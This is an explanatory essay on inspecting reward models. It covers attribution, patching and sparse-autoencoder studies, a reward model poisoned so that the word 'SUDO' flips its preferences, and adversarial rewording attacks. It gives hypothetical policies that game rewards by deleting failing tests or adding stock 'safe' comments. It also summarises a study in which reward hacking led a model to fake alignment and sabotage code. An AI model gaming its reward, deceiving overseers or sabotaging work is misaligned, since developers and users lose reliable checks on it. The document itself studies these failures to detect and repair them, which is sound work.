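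A wrong rule doesn't always produce a bad policy. When the researchers moved the grid network to a version with a goal in each corner, it returned about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere. Policies trained on it still did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal scored higher than not reaching one. But in a grid containing an object that removes all the goals, the network would reward the agent for going to that object. Similarly, if a reward model gives higher scores to programs with no failing tests, A2 could get a high score by deleting the tests.

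### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Inspecting a reward function can therefore raise false alarms. Two functions can look quite different and still make the same policy best. Jenner and Gleave dealt with one well-known source of such differences, called potential shaping. Let $r(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and define a new reward

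$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Over an episode of $T$ steps, each potential added on arriving in a state cancels the one subtracted on leaving it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the final state has potential zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy does not affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. This holds no matter how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

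For example, suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent walks from a start square through a middle square to a goal, earning 1 for the last step. If the three squares have potentials of 2, 3 and 0, the step to the middle now earns $0.9 \times 3 - 2 = 0.7$ and the step to the goal earns $1 + 0 - 3 = -2$. The discounted total for walking straight to the goal falls from 0.9 to −1.1, and the total for waiting one turn first falls from 0.81 to −1.19. Both fall by 2, the potential of the start square, so walking straight there is still better by 0.09, even though someone reading the new rewards might conclude that they punish success.

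Jenner and Gleave therefore simplify a reward before displaying it, by searching for the potential that makes the shaped reward easiest to read. One measure of readability favours rewards that are close to zero on most steps, so a person needs to look at only a few. Another favours rewards that change little from one step to the next, so a person can follow the trend. The search needs only the reward function's outputs, so it does not itself inspect the model's internals, but people can apply other interpretability tools to the result.

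On 10-by-10 grids, the method recovered simple rewards that the researchers had disguised with shaping, including random shaping. But a reward learned from comparisons still looked very noisy after simplification, and one learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. In mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, simplifying the learned rewards made them much clearer but left some noise. The method had removed all the noise from shaped versions of the true reward in that task, so the researchers think the remaining noise reflects real errors in what the reward models had learned rather than harmless differences.

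Shaping preserves which policy is best, but it can make that policy easier or harder to find. In practice, training on two equivalent rewards can therefore produce different policies.

Most language-model reward models score a finished response all at once. If the whole response counts as one action, reward shaping adds a number that depends only on the request. That number can't change which response scores higher, and it cancels out of the comparison loss used in training. So explaining the difference between the scores of two responses to the same request is usually more useful than explaining either score alone.

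### Splitting the score

Nadaf argues that reward models are in some ways easier to analyse than language models that write text. A reward model produces one number instead of probabilities for about 50,000 tokens. Because its last step is the weighted sum $r = w_r^{\top}h_{\text{final}} + b_r$, researchers also know exactly which direction in the final activation raises the score.

The rest of the derivation follows from how these networks are built. Each layer has two parts. An attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the activation at each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total that begins with a vector representing the token, called its embedding. For a network with $L$ layers, the final activation at the last token is

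$$h_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\big(\text{attn}^{(\ell)} + \text{mlp}^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Multiplying a sum by $w_r$ is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, so

$$r = w_r^{\top}h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\big(w_r^{\top}\text{attn}^{(\ell)} + w_r^{\top}\text{mlp}^{(\ell)}\big) + b_r.$$

Each term is the contribution of one part of the network, and the contributions add up exactly to the score.

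In an invented example, activations have three numbers, and reward model 1 has two layers, each treated as a single part. Let $w_r = (2, 1, 0)$ and $b_r = 1$. Layer 1 detects confident wording and records its strength in the third number. Layer 2 copies the third number into the first. The model scores two reviews of the same code, one confident and one hesitant.

| Part | Output for the confident review | Contribution | Output for the hesitant review | Contribution | Difference |
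|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 1, 0) | 2 | (0.5, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | (3, 0, 0) | 6 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| Constant | | 1 | | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 9 | | 5 | 4 |

Attribution assigns the entire difference of 4 to layer 2, although layer 1 detected the confident wording. Layer 1 contributes nothing because $w_r$ gives the third number zero weight.

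Unlike the formula, real models rescale the final activation before computing the score, often by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, show for a language model that the split remains exact if researchers hold the divisor at its value in that run. But the divisor differs between runs. In the example, it would be about 2.72 for the confident review and 1.19 for the hesitant one, so the same embedding output would contribute 0.73 to the first score and 1.68 to the second. Nadaf's library applies the rescaling when it runs the model but not when it splits a score. He describes this as a small inconsistency that he accepts to keep the analysis linear.

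### Results from two reward models

Nadaf released the library, reward-lens, in April 2026 and tested it on two open reward models built on Llama, with about 8 billion parameters each. Skywork-Reward returns a single score. ArmoRM scores each response on 19 objectives and combines those scores in proportions that depend on the request, so it has no single direction that raises the overall score. The library approximates one by averaging the 19 objectives' directions. Each model scored about 695 pairs of responses from the RewardBench benchmark: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

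To see where a preference forms, Nadaf applied $w_r$ to the running total after every layer, as if the network had stopped there. He then found the first layer where the gap between the two responses' scores reached half its final size. In Skywork this happened about 90% of the way through the network for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 93% for verbosity. In ArmoRM it happened earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, and varied much more from pair to pair. He thinks the difference comes from ArmoRM's mixture of objectives.

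The gap shows when the preference appears in the form that the final step uses, and the network may have computed which response is better in an earlier layer. In the three-number example, layer 1 already separates the two reviews, but the gap measured along $w_r$ stays at zero until layer 2.

Attribution also showed large contributions from the end of the network. In both models, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs on helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork, the largest contributors were nearly always MLPs from the last few layers. ArmoRM's contributions were more spread out, and on safety an MLP from the middle of the network was in the top ten for 139 pairs.

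Nadaf then tested whether the parts with large contributions also had the largest effects when he changed them. He took one pair of responses for each of three qualities, patched all 64 attention and MLP parts one at a time with activations from the rejected response, and measured the change in the preferred response's score. For each pair, he calculated the correlation between the parts' rankings by size of contribution and by size of patching effect. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

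| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Attribution failed to predict the patching effects in either model. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the MLPs in the last three layers made the three largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but patching them had almost no effect. Patching had the largest effects at the start of the network, with 30.31 points for the first MLP, 11.53 for the second and 6.09 for the first attention part. On the correctness pair, patching attention parts in the middle of the network had the largest effects.

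### Why attribution and patching can differ

Attribution measures only a part's direct effect on the score. Patching measures the total effect, because it lets the change pass through every later layer. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) defines the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. In the three-number example, copying layer 1's output from the hesitant review into the confident run changes what layer 2 receives, and the score drops from 9 to 5. Layer 1 therefore has a total effect of 4, although its direct effect is 0.

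Later layers can also hide the effect of patching an earlier one. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. After they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more, which partly compensated for the change. Some late MLPs that normally suppressed the most likely answer also suppressed it less once it was weaker. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of what the replacement had removed. If a third layer in the example restored 70% of the drop, patching layer 2 would lower the score by 1.2 points instead of 4.

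McGrath and colleagues also found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, as in Skywork. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports a related mismatch in another transformer, built to find formulas that fit data. Attribution consistently selected more parts of the network than patching did, and the researchers had no principled way to decide how large a contribution had to be to count.

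Nadaf explains his own result in the same way. Removing a late MLP's output can have little effect because parallel paths compensate, whereas nothing later can make up for damage to an early layer. But this can't explain why the last MLP in Skywork had so little effect. No layer comes after it to compensate, so its direct and total effects should be equal apart from the rescaling.

The way the library copies activations may be responsible. If two responses differ in length, it copies only as many positions as the shorter one has. When the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original activation, and the model computes the score from that token. Changes to the last MLP's output at earlier tokens can't affect the last token, because no attention follows that MLP. The patching effect would then be zero however much the MLP contributed.

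The large early effects also call for caution. In Skywork, preferred and rejected responses on helpfulness differed by 6.4 points on average, but patching the first MLP moved the score by 30.31. Replacing one response with the other would normally move the score by roughly the gap between them, so a much larger change suggests that mixing the two texts produced activations unlike those the network computes on ordinary inputs. Nadaf warns that patching can do this, and the library includes a check that measures how far a patched activation lies from normal ones.

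There are good reasons to expect attribution and patching to differ, and Nadaf is right that nobody should use attribution as evidence of a cause. The negative correlations are much weaker evidence about how far the two differ in reward models generally, because they come from one pair per quality in each model and some of the effects may come from the patching method.

### Looking for a preference for confidence

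Nadaf also tested for the fault in reward model 1. The library scores pairs of responses that have the same content but differ in one respect, such as how confident the wording is. It calculates an effect size by dividing the average change in score by the standard deviation of the changes. Skywork scored confident wording lower (−2.08), and ArmoRM scored it higher (+2.40). This is a behavioural test, and each figure comes from two pairs. The other tests used one to three pairs, and Nadaf recommends at least 30 before drawing conclusions.

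An internal test of the same preference gave a different result for Skywork. Nadaf averaged the difference in activations between confident and unconfident texts, and treated the average as a direction for confidence. Its cosine with $w_r$ was 0.261, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way and 0 would mean they were at right angles. Adding the direction to the activation raised the score. But the direction for hedging, which should be roughly the opposite, also had a positive cosine, 0.245, and adding it raised the score too. Both directions probably contain something besides confidence or hedging, such as a general difference in how good the texts were.

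The causal part of this test is also less independent than it looks. By default, the library extracts each direction at the final layer and adds it back there, just before the weighted sum. Apart from the rescaling, the change in score is therefore the amount added multiplied by the direction's overlap with $w_r$. In Skywork, the measured slopes for all six directions that Nadaf tested are between 2.8 and 3 times their cosines, as expected. Adding the directions at an earlier layer would be a stronger test, because the rest of the network would have to process the change.

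### Cost and access

These checks take very different amounts of time. On one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, tracking a preference through Skywork's layers takes about 5 seconds per pair, and attribution takes about 10. Patching all 64 parts takes about 30 minutes per pair, and the full set of bias tests takes about 5 minutes. At these rates, attribution on all 695 pairs would take about two hours and patching would take about two weeks. A company training a large reward model could easily spare that much computing time, so further work can add to the small number of pairs patched so far.

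Outsiders are more limited because Nadaf's methods need the model's weights, and most companies keep the reward models behind their leading products private. In the code example, the developer could inspect both reward models, but a customer deciding whether to trust A2 could not. The library also doesn't yet handle attribution for reward models that score each step of a solution separately.

Even with full access, a developer can't find out which qualities raise the reward model's score just by splitting that score by layer. In Skywork, the ten parts that contributed most were largely the same whether the pair tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. On average, the top-ten lists for two qualities shared about 88% of the parts that appeared in either. So if a developer learned that the last MLP added 5 points to a confident review, they still wouldn't know whether it added them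 for confidence. To find out, researchers need to divide the MLP's output into smaller pieces that people can interpret, which they have mainly tried to do with sparse autoencoders.

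## What sparse autoencoders have found in reward models

A layer's contribution to a score combines everything the layer computes. A sparse autoencoder divides that layer's activation into features, and researchers can measure how much each feature changes the score. If reward model 1 had a feature for confident wording, a developer could measure how many points it adds to a review's score and perhaps subtract them.

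### Measuring a feature's effect

Suppose an autoencoder has approximately rebuilt an activation as $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i + b$. To remove feature $i$, researchers subtract its part, $f_i d_i$, and run the rest of the network on what remains. If $r(h)$ is the score that the rest of the network computes from $h$, the effect of the feature is

$$E_i = r(h) - r(h - f_i d_i).$$

This is a causal test, because it changes the activation and lets the change pass through every later layer. It is also slow, because an autoencoder with 32,000 features would need up to 32,000 runs for each text.

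Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient $\nabla_h r$, which measures how much the score responds to a small change in each number of the activation:

$$E_i \approx f_i\, d_i^{\top}\nabla_h r.$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every feature. Unlike the attribution in reward-lens, this gradient-based estimate includes effects through later layers.

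The invented network with three-number activations shows the difference. For the confident review, layer 1 wrote a 3 in the third number, but attribution gave layer 1 no credit. We can treat this 3 as a feature with strength 3 and direction (0, 0, 1). Layer 2 copies the third number into the first, which has a weight of 2, so a small increase in the feature raises the score by twice as much. The estimated effect is $3 \times 2 = 6$, which matches the drop in the score from 9 to 3 when the feature is removed.

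The estimate is less accurate for real layers. If layer 2 copied the third number only up to a limit of 2, a small change at strength 3 would not affect the score. The estimate would be zero, although removing the feature would lower the score by 4. Averaging the gradient over several strengths between 0 and 3 reduces this error. With strengths of 0.375, 1.125, 1.875 and 2.625, the estimate is 4.5. The result is still an estimate, so researchers use it to make a shortlist and then remove the shortlisted features one at a time.

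### Thanks, apologies and web addresses

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used this procedure on an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained one autoencoder for each of six layers, with about 32,000 features each. From Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 pairs of chat responses, they took the 2,000 pairs whose scores differed most. They used attribution patching to pick out 300 features, then removed these one by one. Testing all 32,000 this way would have taken about 100 times as much computation.

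One feature responded to "I don't know". Removing it raised the score of every response in which it was active. One preferred response rose from 4.79 to 6.02, while the score of the rejected response didn't change because the feature wasn't active there. When Riggs wrote a test prompt for which "I don't know" was the intended reply, an irrelevant sentence about Paris and a joke about the user's mother both scored higher than "I don't know".

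Other features raised scores without any improvement in content. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. So did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong, which also raised scores on questions about *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. If reward model 1 scored responses in the same way, A1 could improve its score by apologising in every review.

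Removing the features rarely closed the whole gap in score. For repetitive responses, Riggs found one feature for the repetition and another for punctuation after repeated text. Removing both closed most of the gap in one example, but in a larger test a gap remained even after he removed several more. The reward model also gave low scores to web addresses, and separate features responded to "https", slashes and ".com". Removing the top five features didn't close that gap either.

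One possible reason is that an autoencoder can split one concept among many features, some of which may not reach the shortlist. Another is that it rebuilds the activation only approximately, so part of what moves the score may not be in any feature. A third is that the responses differed in other ways, such as punctuation. Riggs also reported features that seemed to respond to film titles and famous names, but he couldn't use these features to change scores with prompts of his own.

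The autoencoders for later layers were harder to interpret and reconstructed the activations less accurately. Riggs suggested that late activations in a reward model may not be sums of a few features. If this holds for other reward models, it is a problem, because in Skywork the preference became visible along the scoring direction only near the end of the network, where autoencoders would work least well.

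These were also the most extreme pairs in the dataset, and all of Riggs's own prompts were shorter than 100 tokens, so the features he found are not a fair sample of what the reward model uses on ordinary responses. He said many other features also looked useful, including ones for correct grammar and staying on topic.

### Whether reading examples would have been enough

A commenter on the post asked whether anyone needed autoencoders to find these faults. A developer could read some high-scoring responses, notice that many contain "thank you", add the phrase to other responses and see whether their scores rise. The developer could then fix the training data. The commenter said that people at AI companies already work this way and have found strong biases, such as a preference for long answers.

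Riggs replied that features help people think of hypotheses and isolate an effect. Someone who shortens a response to test for length bias may remove the final full stop without noticing, and the score may fall because the full stop is missing. Features show which other properties that affect the score have changed. But he conceded that he had little confidence that his current method would find every unwanted preference in a large dataset, and he and Brinkmann had not run the comparison.

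Another commenter made the objection more concrete by counting phrases in the dataset's training portion. "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. A developer could have found the source of both habits with a text search, if they had thought to look for those phrases. The habits are also crude, since a rule against web addresses would pick the wrong response in those 199 pairs. The commenter added that the reward model might do better on ordinary responses than on Riggs's artificial ones.

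He and colleagues have since automated something close to the commenter's method with RewardExplainer, which found signs of a preference for polished or prestigious language without using any activations. But its edits sometimes changed two things at once, which is the problem Riggs described. A list of the features that changed might have exposed this. Neither study ran both methods on the same reward model, so it is uncertain how much the autoencoder adds.

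Riggs also said he would be very surprised to find such simple patterns in the reward model behind ChatGPT, because the one he studied was small and trained on inconsistent data. Later studies used better reward models and examined whether features could help repair them.

### Safety features and the preference data

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety-related features, such as refusing to help with fraud. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of responses, and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations three quarters of the way through each network.

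To find candidates, they added up the strength of each feature over all the chosen responses, $a_i^+$, and over all the rejected ones, $a_i^-$. They then calculated

$$s_i = \frac{a_i^+ - a_i^-}{a_i^+ + a_i^- + C},$$

where $C$ is the average of $a_i^+ + a_i^-$ over all features and prevents weak ones from getting extreme values. GPT-4o looked at the texts that activated the top features and rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. In a check on 500 random features, over 80% of its ratings were identical to people's. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features that got a 5.

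The labels can be misleading. GPT-4o labeled the highest-ranked feature as responding to content that engages in or promotes harm, but the feature's $s_i$ was +0.59, so it was stronger in the chosen responses. It may respond to refusals that mention the harm. Someone who read only the label might suppress the feature and make the reward model less safe.

Shi and colleagues then used the features to rate the training pairs. A pair got a high rating if, per token, the chosen response had more of the safe features and fewer of the unsafe ones than the rejected response. They reversed the labels of the highest-rated pairs, trained new reward models on the altered data, and tested them on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of test pairs each model ranked correctly with 5% of the training labels reversed.

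| How they chose the labels to reverse | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the difference in reward-model scores | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 91.9 | 76.8 | not tested | not tested |
| By the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The features identified labels on which the reward models' safety judgements depended, and reversing those labels did not affect chat. Reversing even 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, cut the smaller model's safety score to 83.1. This result also bears on the simple-baseline objection, because GPT-4o-mini rated the pairs by reading them, and reversing the labels selected from its ratings reduced safety scores much less. But GPT-4o-mini was a small model even for its time, and a more capable one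 might have selected labels that mattered more.

This would be more useful to attackers than to developers. Shi and colleagues tried to improve the data by removing the lowest-rated pairs. Removing 4% worked best, raising the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Removing random pairs gave the smaller model safety scores between 91.2 and 93.0, so some of the gain may be noise.

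A low rating also doesn't mean a label is wrong. In one low-rated pair, the prompt asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen response gave writing advice, and the rejected one refused to help with harming living beings. The label was right, but the pair got a rating of −1.39 because the refusal activated the safety features. Removing many pairs like this could teach a reward model to prefer unnecessary refusals. A1 would face a similar problem, because a good review of an insecure login function has to discuss attacks.

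All 32 features were chosen by their correlation with people's choices. Reversing labels shows that the selected pairs affect a new reward model, but not that the original reward model used the features to compute its scores. Shi and colleagues tested whether the original model used one of them, a feature that responds to refusals and to discouraging violence. They multiplied its strength by 5 in 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 in the safety pairs, so the feature does affect the score. The average rise in the chat pairs was 0.02, but this result is less informative because multiplying an inactive feature by 5 leaves it at zero.

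### A reward model with editable weights

Zhang and Shi, with some of the same collaborators, built the autoencoder into the reward model itself. In their design, SARM, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe, the network stops at the autoencoder. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama language model, discarded all the later layers, and computed the score directly from the feature strengths at the last token of the response:

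$$r = \sum_i f_i w_i.$$

They then kept the encoder fixed and trained the earlier layers and the weights $w_i$ on 80,000 preference pairs.

This avoids the gap between attribution and cause that Nadaf found, at least for the features. No later layer can alter a feature's effect, so $f_i w_i$ is exactly what the feature adds to the score. A developer can edit the reward model by changing a weight. Doubling $w_i$ adds another $f_i w_i$ to the score wherever the feature is active and changes nothing elsewhere.

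Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature that correlated best with safety by a constant. Scores for the preferred responses to safety requests went up, and other scores hardly changed. They plotted the scores before and after, which doesn't show whether the edited model ranked more pairs correctly. Since the formula guarantees that only the scores of responses with the feature will change, the experiment mainly tests whether the feature is active on the right responses.

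That depends on what the features respond to, and GPT-4o again wrote the descriptions. A feature labelled "ethical considerations" was active on an invitation to ask further questions. A sentence claiming that an approach makes code reusable and easier to maintain activated two features, labelled "calculations and programming" and "general advice", both with positive weights. A2 might gain points by ending its answers with that sentence, however bad the program was.

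A feature's meaning can also change during training. The encoder stays fixed, but the layers before it change, so a feature can start responding to something new if that helps predict the preferences. Zhang and colleagues wrote their feature descriptions after training, which avoids this problem for the finished model, but a developer who kept training on new feedback would have to check the features again.

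The design didn't make the reward model less accurate. The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, while a conventional Skywork model scored 71.8. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. Newer conventional models now score higher. Results for a second-generation Skywork model in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) average 83.0 over the same six categories, though much of that difference may come from the training data.

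### Preferences that flip under small changes

That paper, from the machine learning conference ICML, concerns reward models that reverse a correct preference after a change that shouldn't matter. To make such changes, the researchers used gradients to find the words that most influenced the score and had GPT-4o reword the text there, repeating this for up to 15 rounds. They also added a warning to the better response and praise to the worse one. Finally, they tested a reward model that other researchers had trained on poisoned data to make the word "SUDO" reverse its preferences, and inserted that word into the requests.

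In one example, the question was which American state grows the most peaches. The poisoned reward model correctly scored California above Georgia unless "SUDO" appeared after the question.

On a dataset about harmless behaviour, rewording reversed between 31% and 53% of the correct preferences of four reward models, and the added phrases reversed between 27% and 76%. The trigger word reversed 92.5% in the poisoned model. These rates come from a search for failures, so ordinary rewording would reverse fewer preferences. They also depend on how well GPT-4o preserved the meaning. But praise and warnings reversed about a third of the correct preferences of two second-generation Skywork models that did very well on benchmarks. So Riggs's reward model was not unusual in responding to stock phrases. A2 might get the same benefit by adding a comment that its database query is safe.

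The researchers trained an autoencoder on the activations of each reward model. They then trained a classifier to tell the altered pairs from the originals, using the differences in feature strength between the two responses. On reworded pairs, with the newer Llama-based Skywork model, this classifier was right 94.6% of the time. A classifier using raw activations was right 50.9% of the time, no better than guessing.

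This result is less impressive than it looks. The classifier had to distinguish altered pairs from untouched ones, so it may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude reworded the text instead. A harder test would have included reworded pairs on which the preference did not flip.

The comparison with raw activations is also uneven. The researchers averaged over all the tokens in a response, but the autoencoder sets weak features to zero at each token before the averaging. This can preserve a strong signal at a few tokens that averaging raw activations would blur. Testing a random encoder, as Zhang and colleagues did in SARM, would have shown whether the learned features mattered or only the zeroing of weak features before averaging.

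The repairs provide better causal evidence. In the simpler one, whenever the reward model scored a response, the researchers suppressed the 200 features that the alterations had strengthened most. In the other, they left the reward model unchanged and trained a small linear formula that adds a correction, computed from all the features, to its score. They tested each repair only on pairs whose preference had flipped, so the unrepaired model got none of them right. Each repair restored the following percentage of preferences for the poisoned reward model:

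| Repair | Rewording | Added phrases | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average change in raw activations | 31.6 | 21.9 | 0.8 |
| Suppress 200 random features | 34.8 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| Suppress the 200 selected features | 35.4 | 50.4 | 95.1 |
| Correction learned from raw activations | 18.6 | 74.9 | 14.0 |
| Correction learned from features | 26.6 | 92.0 | 21.3 |

As a control, the researchers also suppressed random features. For the trigger word, suppressing the selected features restored 95.1% of preferences and suppressing random ones restored 14.1%, so the selected features as a group carry the trigger's effect. For rewording, selected and random features gave almost equal results. Suppressing random features restored about a third of those preferences, perhaps because the responses had nearly equal scores to begin with. The researchers think that rewording changes many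 features that the reward model also needs for legitimate purposes.

Suppressing features had side effects, and in the newer Qwen-based Skywork model, the repair for rewording lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 83.0 to 59.6. Part of the damage may come from replacing the original activation with the autoencoder's approximate copy. The poisoned model lost about as many correct preferences on unaltered pairs from suppressing random features as from suppressing the selected ones. The learned correction avoids this damage because it uses the features without changing the activations, and it left the Qwen model's score at 83.0.

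All the repairs needed examples of the problem. To find the features for the trigger, the researchers had to know that the trigger was "SUDO". They showed that the correction for added phrases also worked on phrases that weren't used to develop it. In the newer Llama-based model, it restored 68.7% of preferences for those phrases, compared with 81.3% for the phrases that were used. But they didn't test whether features could reveal an unknown trigger, which a developer who downloads someone else's reward model would need to do.

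### Repairs with and without features

Someone who already knows which bias to remove may not need an autoencoder. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that they still favoured long, flattering and overconfident answers. A simple linear change to the models' activations reduced some biases but did not work well on others. It needed little labelled data and did not make the scores worse overall. This linear method is the obvious one to try first on reward model 1, since the developer could collect pairs of confident and hesitant reviews as easily for it as for an autoencoder.

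*SteerRM* (2026) compares responses that differ only in format or style, finds the autoencoder features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them in an existing reward model. People using this method still have to choose which bias to target. *BiasReducer* (2026) criticises existing editing methods for this limitation, and argues that work with sparse features has not yet turned interpretable properties into reusable edits. The repair studies have mostly not tested whether features can reveal a bias nobody suspected.

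*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to reward models that score steps of mathematical reasoning. It selects features whose average strength differs between normal and reward-hacking samples, so the selection is correlational, despite the title. In one layer, about 3,600 features were active on average after training, far more than the 20 to 100 that Riggs and Brinkmann regard as good. Nobody could explain a score by reading through that many.

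The purpose of repairing a reward model is to get a better policy. Riggs and Brinkmann, Shi and colleagues, the instability researchers, and Zhang and colleagues (2025) did not go beyond the reward model's scores. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes using SARM to pick the best of several responses from a policy, but this doesn't train the policy. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a small reward model built from autoencoder features works in the later stages of training a language model, but they built it new and did not repair a faulty one.

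The closest comparison, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), comes from outside this line of work. It splits a reward model's internal representation into a part that is allowed to affect the score and a part for irrelevant properties such as length. The researchers did train policies with the resulting reward model and report that the policies improved. This suggests that changes inside a reward model can carry over to a policy, but the split was made while the reward model was being trained, and it may not work as well if made by editing the model afterward.

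A repaired reward model can score fixed pairs well and still fail in training. After Riggs removed the five strongest features for web addresses, the reward model still gave lower scores to responses containing them. If a developer removed the main features for confidence from reward model 1 in the same way, some of the effect might survive in features the developer hadn't found, and A1 could exploit it over thousands of training steps. The developer would have to retrain A1 on the edited reward model and check whether A1's confident verdicts on code had become more accurate or had only changed in wording.

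## The case for inspecting the policy as well

Suppose a developer has repaired reward model 2 so that it scores safe login functions above unsafe ones. A2 may still write unsafe ones. The reward model determines what training encourages, but customers use the policy, and a policy's behaviour can differ in several ways from what its reward model favours.

### How a policy can go wrong under a good reward model

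A reward-result gap can arise if training stops before A2 has learned to write safe queries. Ordinary tests would usually reveal this, and more training might fix it.

A policy may also learn a different objective that earns the same score. Suppose every training task came with thorough tests, and reward model 2 correctly gave high scores to programs that worked. A2 could learn to write programs that work, or learn to pass whatever tests it finds. Both habits would produce the same programs and earn the same scores during training, but they would produce different programs for a customer whose tests were incomplete or who let A2 edit them. Inspecting reward model 2 couldn't show which habit A2 had learned, because the difference is in A2's weights.

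Finally, a policy may find outputs that the reward model scores too highly. The simplest form of this search is best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a fraction $q$ of A2's programs contain a trick that reward model 2 scores above any honest program. The chance that the selected program contains the trick is

$$1 - (1 - q)^N.$$

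If 1% of the programs contain the trick, the chance that at least one sample contains it is 15% with 16 samples and 92% with 256. A developer who checked the reward model on 50 typical programs would have about a 60% chance of never seeing the trick.

A reward model with such an error isn't sound, but developers can only know that a reward model has passed the checks they ran. The policy's outputs show which of the remaining errors matter.

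### High scores for biased responses

*Alignment Tampering* describes a bias, overuse of the word "AI", that spread even though the reward models didn't favour it. The researchers chose four reward models that do well on RewardBench, including SARM and a second-generation Skywork model. For each of 1,000 requests, a language model wrote two responses with similar content, one of which used "AI" often. All four reward models usually preferred the other response.

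The researchers then used the same reward models for best-of-N sampling, with up to 16 responses from a policy whose biased responses were also better written. This time, all four gave the biased responses higher scores on average. Each reward model has its own scale, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Reward model | Similar pairs: share in which the biased response won | Similar pairs: mean score, biased / unbiased | Best-of-N: mean score, biased / unbiased |
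|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 24.2% | 3.18 / 7.70 | −6.34 / −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.07 / −0.04 | −0.10 / −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 8.96 / 10.53 | 6.43 / −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.75 / 3.11 | 2.44 / 1.42 |

The more responses the reward models had to choose from, the more often they selected a biased one. They correctly preferred better-written responses, but those responses were also more often biased. Anyone who inspected the reward models for a preference for "AI" would have found a slight preference against it and might have concluded that the bias couldn't spread.

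The researchers deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. The experiment shows that people should examine the policy, but not that they need to look inside it, since anyone could find this bias by counting how often a word appears. The researchers also tried to detect the problem from activations, by checking whether a policy's responses to one request formed two separate clusters. The policy had the problem on only 44% of the requests they flagged, and they missed 44% of the requests where it did.

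### Side effects of learning to hack rewards

A policy that learns to hack rewards may also change in ways that its reward doesn't measure. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this at the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training programme. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. As a coding agent, it sometimes attempted sabotage, including of the study's own code.

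The coding tasks did not directly reward any of this other behaviour. Standard safety training on chat-like requests made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

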